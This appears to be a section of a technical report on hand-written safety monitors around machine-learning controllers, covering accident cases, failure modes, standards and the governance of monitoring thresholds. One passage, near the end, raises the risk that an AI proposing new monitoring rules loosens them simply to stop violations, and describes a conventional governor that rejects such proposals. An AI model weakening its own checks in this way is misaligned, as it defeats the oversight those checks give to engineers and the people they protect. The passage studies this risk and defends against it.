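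## How hand-written monitors fail in practice

Most of the monitors described so far ran in simulators or in trials that their designers controlled. There is less evidence from everyday engineering, and it comes mainly from interviews, literature reviews, and accident and recall records.

### What engineers find difficult

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning. Eight came from five companies in fields including cars, automated driving, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics with industry experience. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers sorted 77 statements about monitoring into five groups of problems.

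**Opaque models.** Four interviewees could observe only the model's inputs and outputs, so they could not explain how it fails. Sometimes the reason was commercial, such as a supplier refusing to disclose details. Some rules can still be written without access to the model's internals, since the failure table for the pedestrian detector needs only the detector's outputs. But monitors that check a network's internal values cannot be used.

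Five interviewees had trouble defining what a runtime check should measure and where to set the limit. One asked which score would ensure that a classification is correct. Heyn and colleagues recommend relating a model's confidence to its measured performance before using that confidence in a monitor.

**Missing guidelines for data**

A monitor can also pick out situations worth adding to the training data. To do that, it needs a measure of how varied the data already is, which the interviewees didn't have.

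A slow monitor can make the whole system miss its deadlines, because computers in cars have little capacity to spare. One developer added that passing results through a "second opinion" lowers the share of real objects the system reports.

Existing safety standards gave little guidance on learned components, so companies often based the safety argument on a conventional monitor alone. One interviewee objected that "safety is now moved from the model to the monitor". Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the two, which could make monitors smaller and faster. But this only works if someone can show that the model meets its share, and engineers turned to monitors because that is hard to do.

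The study identifies problems but can't show how common they are. Contacts at the companies proposed the interviewees, and five of the eight quotations about monitoring come from one developer of automated driving functions. The study is also several years old.

### What companies actually monitor

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 100 academic publications and 36 other sources, such as tool documentation, company websites and white papers. The most commonly monitored aspects were the model's performance, drift in its input data, and anomalies. A fair number of the sources also covered operational measures, especially response time. Most of this monitoring can show that a model is getting worse but is too slow to stop a car.

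Safety gets more attention in universities than in industry. Safety violations made up 17 percent of the motivations in the academic literature and 8 percent in the rest, while declining model performance made up 13 and 28 percent, respectively.

The review's tables list 21 studies of safety monitoring. Seven use written rules, 13 use learned methods and one uses both. Naveed and colleagues class none of the 21 as an industrial evaluation. Across all topics, only 18 of the 136 studies were evaluated in industry, and those concentrated on performance, drift and data quality. Only one of the 136 aimed to prevent alert fatigue, although false alarms can lead people to switch a monitor off.

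These figures are an imperfect guide to what companies do, because about a third of the non-academic sources are preprints, many of the others describe products, and a carmaker has little reason to publish its braking rules. The review does show how little public evidence exists about safety rules in service. The best available evidence about those rules comes from records of failures.

### Uber, 2018: a one-second delay

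The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation of the Tempe crash, published in 2019, found that the car's radar detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. Whenever the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path properly. The design also didn't account for people crossing outside a marked crossing.

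Uber's driving software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the car hit a pedestrian at about 39 miles per hour, but then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard, or the safety operator time to take over. If a crash was unavoidable by the end of the delay, the software sounded a warning and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard.

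A rough calculation shows how the delay may have affected the impact speed. When the delay began, the car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour and was some 22 metres from the pedestrian. If it had braked then at 7 m/s², it would have needed about 26 metres to stop, so it would still have hit her. But the impact speed would have been around 17 miles per hour with instant brakes, or 26 with brakes that take 0.3 seconds to respond.

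The car also had a separate monitor, Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. According to the NTSB, Uber did this because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Those are the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that the disabled system had the most useful rule in the car.

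The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone as the probable cause, not any of these design decisions. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber later removed the delay and kept Volvo's braking on.

### Cruise, 2023: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

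According to Cruise's recall notice, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to move the car out of traffic when the car should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

Pulling over is usually sensible, because other traffic can hit a car that stops in its lane. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or caught on it, and Cruise's software pulled over without establishing this. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision.

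Staying still would be wrong for a robot arm that has pinned someone, but a car that can't tell where the person is should probably stay put and call for help.

### Waymo, 2025: stopping for a school bus, then driving on

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In late 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explains why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers submit to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

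The cars also had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited for a bus, its software could calculate that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. Waiting for a bus and clearing the path are each reasonable on their own. It isn't clear from the form whether engineers wrote these behaviours as rules or fitted them to data.

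The conflict stayed hidden until August 2025, when a software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The features for priority vehicles predated that release, but the software treated a waiting car as being in the way only after the predictions changed. A rule can therefore become dangerous when a component that supplies its inputs changes, even if nobody edits the rule.

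Waymo reports no collisions and 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour. It also says the systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working as the cars passed the buses. The new software prioritises staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way.

### Waymo, 2026: closed freeway lanes

The entries into construction zones were harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo also filled in, lists 13 of them. Six were in Phoenix in April, when cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

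Waymo attributes the May entries to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It does not specify how many cars had each fault. The first is a perception failure and the second is a conflict between rules, so they need different remedies. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause blank.

After the April entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures. The cars still entered closed lanes in May. In June, Waymo installed software that was supposed to recognise the zones better, give them more priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. Slowing down when in doubt is a good addition because it doesn't depend on the software fully recognising the zone.

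The new software did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from these events. There were thus 11 entries in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. It is unclear from this comparison whether the software helped, because neither report gives freeway mileage and the spring list may be incomplete.

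By 30 November Waymo had no fix for the fault and had taken its cars off freeways, after California banned them from freeways there. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the cars had been allowed on freeways in five of the company's operating areas. Removing freeways from the operational design domain is a crude rule that also removes the benefit of driving on them, but it is easy to enforce because a map shows where they are.

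Waymo used the same kind of remedy for flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) describes an empty car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. In such cases the cars could detect the water and slow down but still drive into it. As an interim response, Waymo tightened the weather limits on operation and updated its maps, according to the regulator's letter of acknowledgement (NHTSA, 2026).

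### A radiotherapy machine and a refinery

Two older, well-documented cases from medicine and industry involve no learned component. They are still relevant because the safeguards that failed were conventional ones of the kind engineers now put around neural networks.

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, investigated the accidents with Clark Turner. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that blocked a dangerous beam, but the Therac-25 relied on software for many of these checks. One of them checked the position of a critical part. The program added 1 to a counter on each pass and ran the check whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could only hold values up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check.

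The machine also stopped so often for minor faults that operators got used to its error messages. For many of these faults, they could resume treatment by pressing one key. In one of the accidents in Texas, the operator did this after the first overdose, and the patient received a second.

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had overfilled a distillation tower during start-up. The tower was about 50 metres tall, but its level gauge covered only the bottom few metres. Once the liquid had risen past that range, the gauge showed the level slowly falling, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. A monitoring rule based on that gauge would not have detected a problem at the most dangerous moment.

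### Six ways a rule can fail

These cases cover six kinds of failure, and several of them involve more than one:

| Failure | Example | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard not listed | Uber: no allowance for people crossing away from a crossing | Near misses or operator takeovers that match no row of the hazard table | Add the row; write a rule for any solid object in the path |
| Condition not observable | Texas City: liquid above the gauge's range | A reading that contradicts another quantity, such as the flow into the tower | Add an independent sensor; treat readings near the end of the range as unknown |
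| Threshold or response wrong for the context | Waymo: slows for a flooded road but does not stop | The rule fires and the hazard continues; failures cluster in one kind of weather or road | Set limits for each context, or exclude the context |
| Rules in conflict | Waymo: waits for a school bus, then moves out of its way | The machine starts one response and then reverses it | Set an explicit order of priority; test the rules together |
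| Intervention harmful | Cruise: pulls over with a person under the car | Simulated or real interventions that lead to a second incident | Write a precondition for each intervention, and a response for when it can't be confirmed |
| Rule delayed, overridden or switched off because of false alarms | Uber: one-second delay; Therac-25: operators continue after an error | Frequent overrides; growing confirmation delays; hours with the rule disabled | Reduce the false alarms; provide other protection until the rule is back |

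The flooding case belongs in the third row only provisionally, since a weak response could have causes other than a badly chosen limit. Volvo's emergency braking is not an example for the last row, because the NTSB says it was disabled because of interference and conflicting commands. The early signs are mostly inferences from the cases, and nobody has measured how reliably they predict an accident.

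The school-bus case shows how such a sign can work. Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September 2025. In October, engineers investigated why cars were passing stopped buses more often and found the conflict. The corrected software had reached every car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. This worked without an onboard monitor that could recognise the error, but it required a fleet large enough for a change in the rate to be visible.

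Suppose a fleet normally has two such events a month and then has six. If the underlying rate were still two, six or more events would occur in only about 1.7 percent of months. A company that tracks a hundred kinds of event would get one or two such alarms every month by chance, so it should give most weight to a rise that follows a software release. A small fleet with one event every two years would have almost no data for detecting a rise.

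Override logs are quicker to use. A team can count how often people dismiss an alarm, and measure how long each rule stays switched off and how much confirmation delay the designers have added since the first version. At Uber, the added delay would have been one second, which was most of the time left when the software predicted the collision.

Harmful interventions and conflicts between rules are harder to find by counting, because each can be rare and serious. Testing works better for both. For each pair of rules, a team can look for a situation where both apply but require different actions. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, which is manageable. For each intervention, the team can check what happens if the machine has misclassified the event that triggered it. For Cruise's software, this would have included a frontal collision that the car mistakes for a side impact.

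The fault in the Therac-25's counter fits none of the six rows, because the rule was right but the program did not always run it. Code review, or a proof that the program implements the rule, can find this kind of fault, and it is much easier to find in a short program than in a neural network.

### What accident records leave out

The cases above can't be used to estimate how often hand-written rules fail, because when a rule works there is usually nothing to report. The F-16 that recovered by itself over Arizona is a rare exception. Suppose a braking rule prevents an accident in 990 of 1,000 real hazards. The public record will contain ten failures and perhaps no successes, and it would look the same for a rule that prevented an accident in only 10 of 20.

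Leveson and Turner found that one of the Therac-25's software errors was also present in an earlier model, the Therac-20. In the Therac-20, the error blew fuses instead of causing radiation overdoses, because that machine had independent hardware interlocks. Those interlocks became widely known only because the Therac-25 was built without them.

Rules that people can read are also easier to correct. Investigators could time Uber's delay to the second, find out why the company had added it, and judge whether the reason was good enough. Waymo could describe the school-bus conflict in a few sentences and reverse the order of priority. Engineers could have retrained a fitted monitor that behaved the same way, but they would have had more trouble showing that the fault was gone.

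Readable rules do not help much when perception is the problem. A clear rule against entering closed lanes won't stop a car that fails to recognise that a lane is closed. People can also miss conflicts between readable rules if they don't compare them. Waymo's features for priority vehicles were in the software before the release that exposed the conflict.

Companies could provide better evidence by logging every intervention and reviewing a sample to judge whether the hazard was real and whether the response helped. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, the figure covers the whole system, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from monitoring rules and how much from better driving. Publishing how often each rule fired, and how many of those interventions reviewers considered necessary,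 would begin to separate the two.

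## Standards, approval and changing rules in service

Aircraft and higher-risk medical devices need an authority's approval before use. Carmakers in the US certify their own vehicles, and factories often bring in an independent assessor. Whoever judges the monitor will mostly rely on texts about how to derive, build and test a safety function. These texts don't specify the monitoring rules, so engineers have to derive them.

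### What the current texts cover

According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 covers hardware faults and development mistakes in cars, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough. Engineers use these together with ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI. A missed pedestrian can fall under ISO 26262 if the camera image froze, ISO 21448 if glare was the cause, or ISO/PAS 8800 if the training data had a gap.

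ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) applies to series-production vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends deriving safety requirements from sources that include weaknesses found in operation, so a near miss can lead to a new requirement after the car is on sale.

Yang and Wang argue that their pedestrian monitor supports compliance because it links each safety goal to a formal rule, and each rule to its verdicts and logs. An assessor would want those links, but no assessor has tested the argument.

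In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, to follow its earlier *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2), if it learns by supervised or unsupervised methods. Reinforcement learning and generative AI are planned for later. The proposal could therefore cover a network trained on labelled runway images, but not a collision-avoidance controller trained by trial and error, even one with a good monitor. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

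The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard in industry, advises against using AI to correct faults. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is more open to AI and covers its use inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a design tool. Nemko, a testing company, points out that this report is informative only. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements, according to the German standards body DIN.

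The ISO/IEC scheme classifies AI by how the system uses it and by how far existing methods can assure it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to a model that predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread. The model is at usage level D because it only informs the operators. A separate emergency shutdown provides the protection, and engineers can apply existing methods to it because it uses conventional logic.

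For medical devices, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get later changes approved in advance. FDA published a broader draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. The final version is on the B-list of an FDA agenda, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that its guidance creates no legally enforceable duties.

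The EU's AI Act requires risk management, logging, human oversight and robustness for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act applies to aircraft indirectly, through rules that EASA is now drafting.

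| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, IEC 61508 | Published standards; voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification; voluntary in the same way |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (the 2024 report) | Informative only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft, still in development in October 2026 |
| EASA guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance |
| EASA specifications of November 2025 | Proposal |
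| FDA text on change plans | Final guidance, not binding |
| FDA text on AI-enabled devices | Draft guidance |
| EU AI Act | Law; high-risk duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |

ISO 26262 is voluntary in the sense that a company breaks no law by ignoring it, but after an accident the company will have to explain why it did less than the rest of its industry.

### One hazard traced through a safety argument

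An approving body needs to see why the monitoring rules are enough. This argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which supports every claim with evidence and reasoning. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of this approach.

The runway hazard shows what such an argument contains. The test results here are hypothetical:

| Part of the argument | Content | What would make it false |
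|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The aircraft runs off the side of the runway | – |
| Rule | Offset, measurement error and drift must add up to less than 15 metres; otherwise slow down or halt | The runway is narrower than the map shows |
| Assumptions | The limits for GPS error and drift are correct | GPS interference; a slippery surface |
| Evidence about the program | A proof that the code matches the rule | A fault in the processor |
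| Evidence about the rule | The monitor stopped the aircraft in time in all of 300 independent network failures | Failures in service differ from those in the test |
| Remaining risk | At most one departure in 100,000 taxi runs | The network fails more than once in 1,000 runs |

The last row combines two figures. If the network would steer off the runway once in 1,000 runs, and the tests limit the monitor's miss rate to 1 percent, the remaining risk is

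$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5} \text{ per run}$$

The third column shows where this could go wrong. Snow hides the centreline and makes the aircraft slide further than the rule allows for. Suppose one run in 1,000 is on snow, and the network fails in a tenth of those runs. If the monitor stops the aircraft too late in all of those cases, snow alone causes one departure in 10,000 runs, ten times the figure in the table. The team would have to ban use of the network on snow, which requires another rule, a way to detect snow, and evidence for both.

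Some of these claims can be checked in service. Schubert and colleagues describe safety performance indicators, measurable quantities attached to the claims in a safety case. For the last row, a suitable indicator is the number of times the monitor stops the aircraft. If it makes ten justified stops in 1,000 runs, the network is failing about ten times as often as assumed in the argument, even if every aircraft has stayed on the runway.

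Other claims remain unproven for longer. If a safety argument relies on a novelty detector, the team should list as an unproven assumption that the detector's training data is varied enough, and specify what data they will collect to test this.

Assessors also need a target to compare the remaining risk with. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already divided the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into targets for its AI components. It finds that nobody has done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under some conditions and otherwise hand control back to the driver. Without a target, an assessor can check the arithmetic but cannot judge whether one departure in 100,000 runs is acceptable.

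### Why the simple monitor gets the higher rating

Safety standards rate functions by how much safety depends on them. ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. A fifth rating, QM ("quality management"), is below ASIL A and requires only ordinary good development practice. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only when needed, SIL 1 requires fewer than one failure in 10 demands, SIL 2 fewer than one in 100, and SIL 3 fewer than one in 1,000.

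Suppose a neural network steers a car, and the steering function is rated ASIL D. Engineers have no accepted way to develop the network to that level, but they can add a monitor that prevents the hazard whatever the network does. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* explains that the monitor then takes over the original rating, and engineers can treat the network as QM. This makes sense because safety now depends on the monitor, a short program that compares numbers, and engineers know how to develop such a program to ASIL D.

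The lower rating for the network is only justified if its failures cannot disable the monitor. Besides shared causes such as a dirty lens, *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* requires engineers to look for cascading failures, in which the network's fault spreads to the monitor, for example because the network overloads a shared processor and the monitor's check runs late. The monitor therefore needs:

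- its own sensor data, or data that a fault in the network's inputs can't corrupt
- guaranteed power, memory and processing time
- thresholds that the network cannot overwrite
- priority over the network at the brakes or valves

A monitor that uses the network's output loses some of this separation. In Bansal and colleagues' newer design, for example, the learned lane detection becomes part of the safety function, so it needs a matching safety rating.

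The arrangement also fails where no simple monitor can prevent the hazard. If only a camera network can detect a pedestrian on the kerb, the network keeps the high rating. A fitted monitor usually won't change that. In the runway-detection experiment, the three monitors together missed about half of the network's errors, while even SIL 1 requires fewer than one failure in ten.

### What should trigger a new analysis

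A safety argument applies to one version of the system in one set of conditions. These events should reopen it:

| Event | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The network is retrained | Its failure rates, and any limits fitted to its internal values | All tests of the network together with the monitor |
| The system moves to a new site | The assumed mix of conditions | Failure and false-alarm rates; limits that depend on the site |
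| A sensor is replaced or moved | Measurement error, delay and independence | Margins, fault injection, the search for common causes |
| A near miss occurs | The completeness of the hazard table | The table row concerned, or a new row |
| Other software that feeds the rule changes | The meaning of the rule's inputs | Tests of all the rules together |

Of these changes, retraining requires the most work. When programmers change one branch of an ordinary program, they can work out which other parts depend on it and retest only those. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* notes that this is impossible for a network, because nobody can trace which behaviours the new weights have affected, so the team has to revalidate the whole system. If a monitor never reads the network's internal values, its own tests remain valid and only its combined tests with the network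 need repeating.

Using a system at a new site can cause problems even if the software hasn't changed. The National Academies give the example of an imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used with very different patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. The earlier rule that withholds a finding when the patient's age or scanner is outside the tested range would catch part of this change, but not a difference in how common each disease is.

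The last row is the easiest to overlook because the team that changes the other software may not know the rule exists. Waymo's school-bus conflict arose this way.

### Who may change a threshold

In the earlier example, lowering the insulin threshold $\beta_1$ from 1.1 to 0.8 units would let two of the four dangerous cuts through. Such a change is easy to make and looks harmless because a threshold is a single number.

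Schubert and colleagues separate the safety engineers, who set the requirements, from the function experts, who know how each part works and fails. In a sensible procedure, a function expert proposes the new value, a safety engineer checks it against the hazard and the margin, and a third person approves it. The log should record the old and new values, the reason, the tests and the approver. Operators should be able to stop the machine or restrict it further, but not loosen a rule because it keeps firing.

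Making a rule stricter can also be unsafe, as with limits on insulin, so changes in both directions need a review unless the team has shown in advance that one direction is harmless.

A full approval for every patient would be impractical, and FDA's change plans offer a way to avoid it. A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. FDA reviews it with the original application. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each, though the guidance also sets out which changes still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

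A hypothetical plan for an insulin pump with a learned controller could allow $\beta_1$ to vary between 0.9 and 1.4 units per patient. The value could be fitted on a simulator matched to the patient, tested by replaying two weeks of the patient's data, and rejected if it misses more hazards than the group threshold. The assessment would cover low and high glucose. The plan would not cover adding meal information to the rule, because that changes what the rule checks.

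### When an AI proposes the new rule

A program could propose a better rule when the current one no longer fits, without waiting for an engineer to notice. But it might weaken the rule, because that is the easiest way to stop the violations.

*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) presents a way to control changes to monitoring rules in service. The rules have the form "after event A, response B must follow within a specified time, in at least a specified share of cases". The designer permanently fixes a set of triggering events, part of the response, and the permitted range of time limits and success rates. An AI can propose changes to the rest. A conventional program, the governor, rejects any proposal that breaks these restrictions and tests the others on new data before activating them.

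The governor doesn't use the observed success rate directly. It subtracts an allowance for chance. If a share $\hat p$ of $q$ cases succeeded, the proposal gets credit only for

$$L = \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_q)}{2q}}, \qquad \delta_q = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 q^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. The values of $\delta_q$ add up to $\delta$ over all sample sizes, so the governor can check after every case and still keep the total probability of error within $\delta$. Ordinary tests do not give this guarantee. In one simulation, the true success rate was 89.9 percent and the rule required 90 percent. An ordinary test, repeated after every case, wrongly approved 190 of 1,000 proposals, while Lanotte's bound approved none.

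The title refers to the less obvious problem that a proposal can leave the protected parts untouched and do well on average, yet still fail in the cases that matter most. The governor therefore calculates $L$ for all cases and for the protected cases alone, and both values must be high enough.

Lanotte illustrates this with a simulated record of 30,000 alarms for low blood oxygen. The existing rule required staff to document an intervention within three time steps in at least 90 percent of cases, and the AI proposed to extend this to eight. About a tenth of the alarms were critical and therefore protected. These are the results for the proposed rule:

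| | Share answered in time | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 95.3% | A test of all alarms alone would have activated the rule after 3,321 alarms |
| Critical alarms | 60.8% | The governor never activated it |

The longer limit looked successful because staff answered nearly all the routine alarms in time, but they were still missing four in ten of the critical alarms. If the governor had accepted the longer limit, the monitor would have given staff more time for the critical alarms too.

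The case demonstrates the mechanism but isn't evidence about real hospitals. Lanotte set the simulated response rates to 99 percent for routine alarms and 60 percent for critical ones, so a correct governor had to refuse the proposal. Refusing it doesn't help the patients. The monitor keeps reporting violations of the old rule, and somebody still has to find out why staff respond late.

Approval is slow when protected cases are rare. With $\delta = 0.0125$, approving a rule with a 90 percent requirement takes 928 protected cases without a failure. If one alarm in 100 is critical, that means about 92,800 alarms. The governor can also fail to approve good rules for a long time. When the true success rate on protected cases was 92 percent, it approved none of 100 proposals before the simulation ended. This error is safer than approving a bad rule as long as the old rule is still adequate. If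 conditions have changed so much that the old rule is dangerous, a person has to intervene.

Approval does not guarantee that the rule will keep working. Lanotte states that the result applies beyond the cases already observed only if conditions stay the same.

The governor applies to each alarm the rule in force when the alarm began. In the simulation, an intervention after six time steps is on time under the eight-step rule but late under the three-step rule. If the log doesn't record the rule version, a team that changes its rules can't tell afterwards whether staff did what was required.

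### A monitor that updates itself after every run

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that changes without anyone's approval. It predicts whether a robot arm controlled by a neural network is about to fail its task. The monitor is a small network whose last layer combines 130 numbers into a risk score. After each run, the software refits only this layer, using the run's success or failure.

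The alarm threshold $\tau$ also moves, but only after successful runs, because an alarm can only be false if the run succeeds:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.05 \times (\text{alarm} - 0.1)$$

"Alarm" is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm and 0 otherwise. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance at the target rate of one false alarm in every ten successful runs.

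In simulation, false alarms occurred in 8.2 to 8.9 percent of successful runs, close to the target of 10 percent. When the lighting and the objects changed at the same time, the rate rose to between 19 and 37 percent.

The team also replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, in which the task or the controller version changed without warning. They measured how often a failed run got a higher risk score than a successful run of the same task. Guessing would give 50 percent. The unchanged monitor scored 53.6 percent and the updated one 65.6 percent, so updating helps, but the updated monitor still ranks about one pair in three wrongly. In the first ten runs after a change, which may be the most dangerous, it did no better than the unchanged monitor. Before any change, it did slightly worse.

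Jadhav and colleagues had too few real recordings to measure a false-alarm rate, and they have not yet run the monitor on a live robot. A live test matters because a safety monitor has to intervene, and when it stops a run, nobody learns whether that run would have failed. Each intervention therefore removes information required for the monitor's next update. They acknowledge this problem and have studied it only in replay.

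The threshold rule also limits only false alarms. After a series of them the threshold rises, and the monitor may then miss real failures. This is acceptable when a robot might drop a toy, but not when it works next to people. According to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, the ISO/IEC scheme permits online updating at usage level D, where a separate conventional function provides the protection. That makes level D a reasonable place for such a monitor. Even there, engineers should set a ceiling for the threshold, as Lanotte's designer does for time limits, and have a person investigate when the threshold reaches it.
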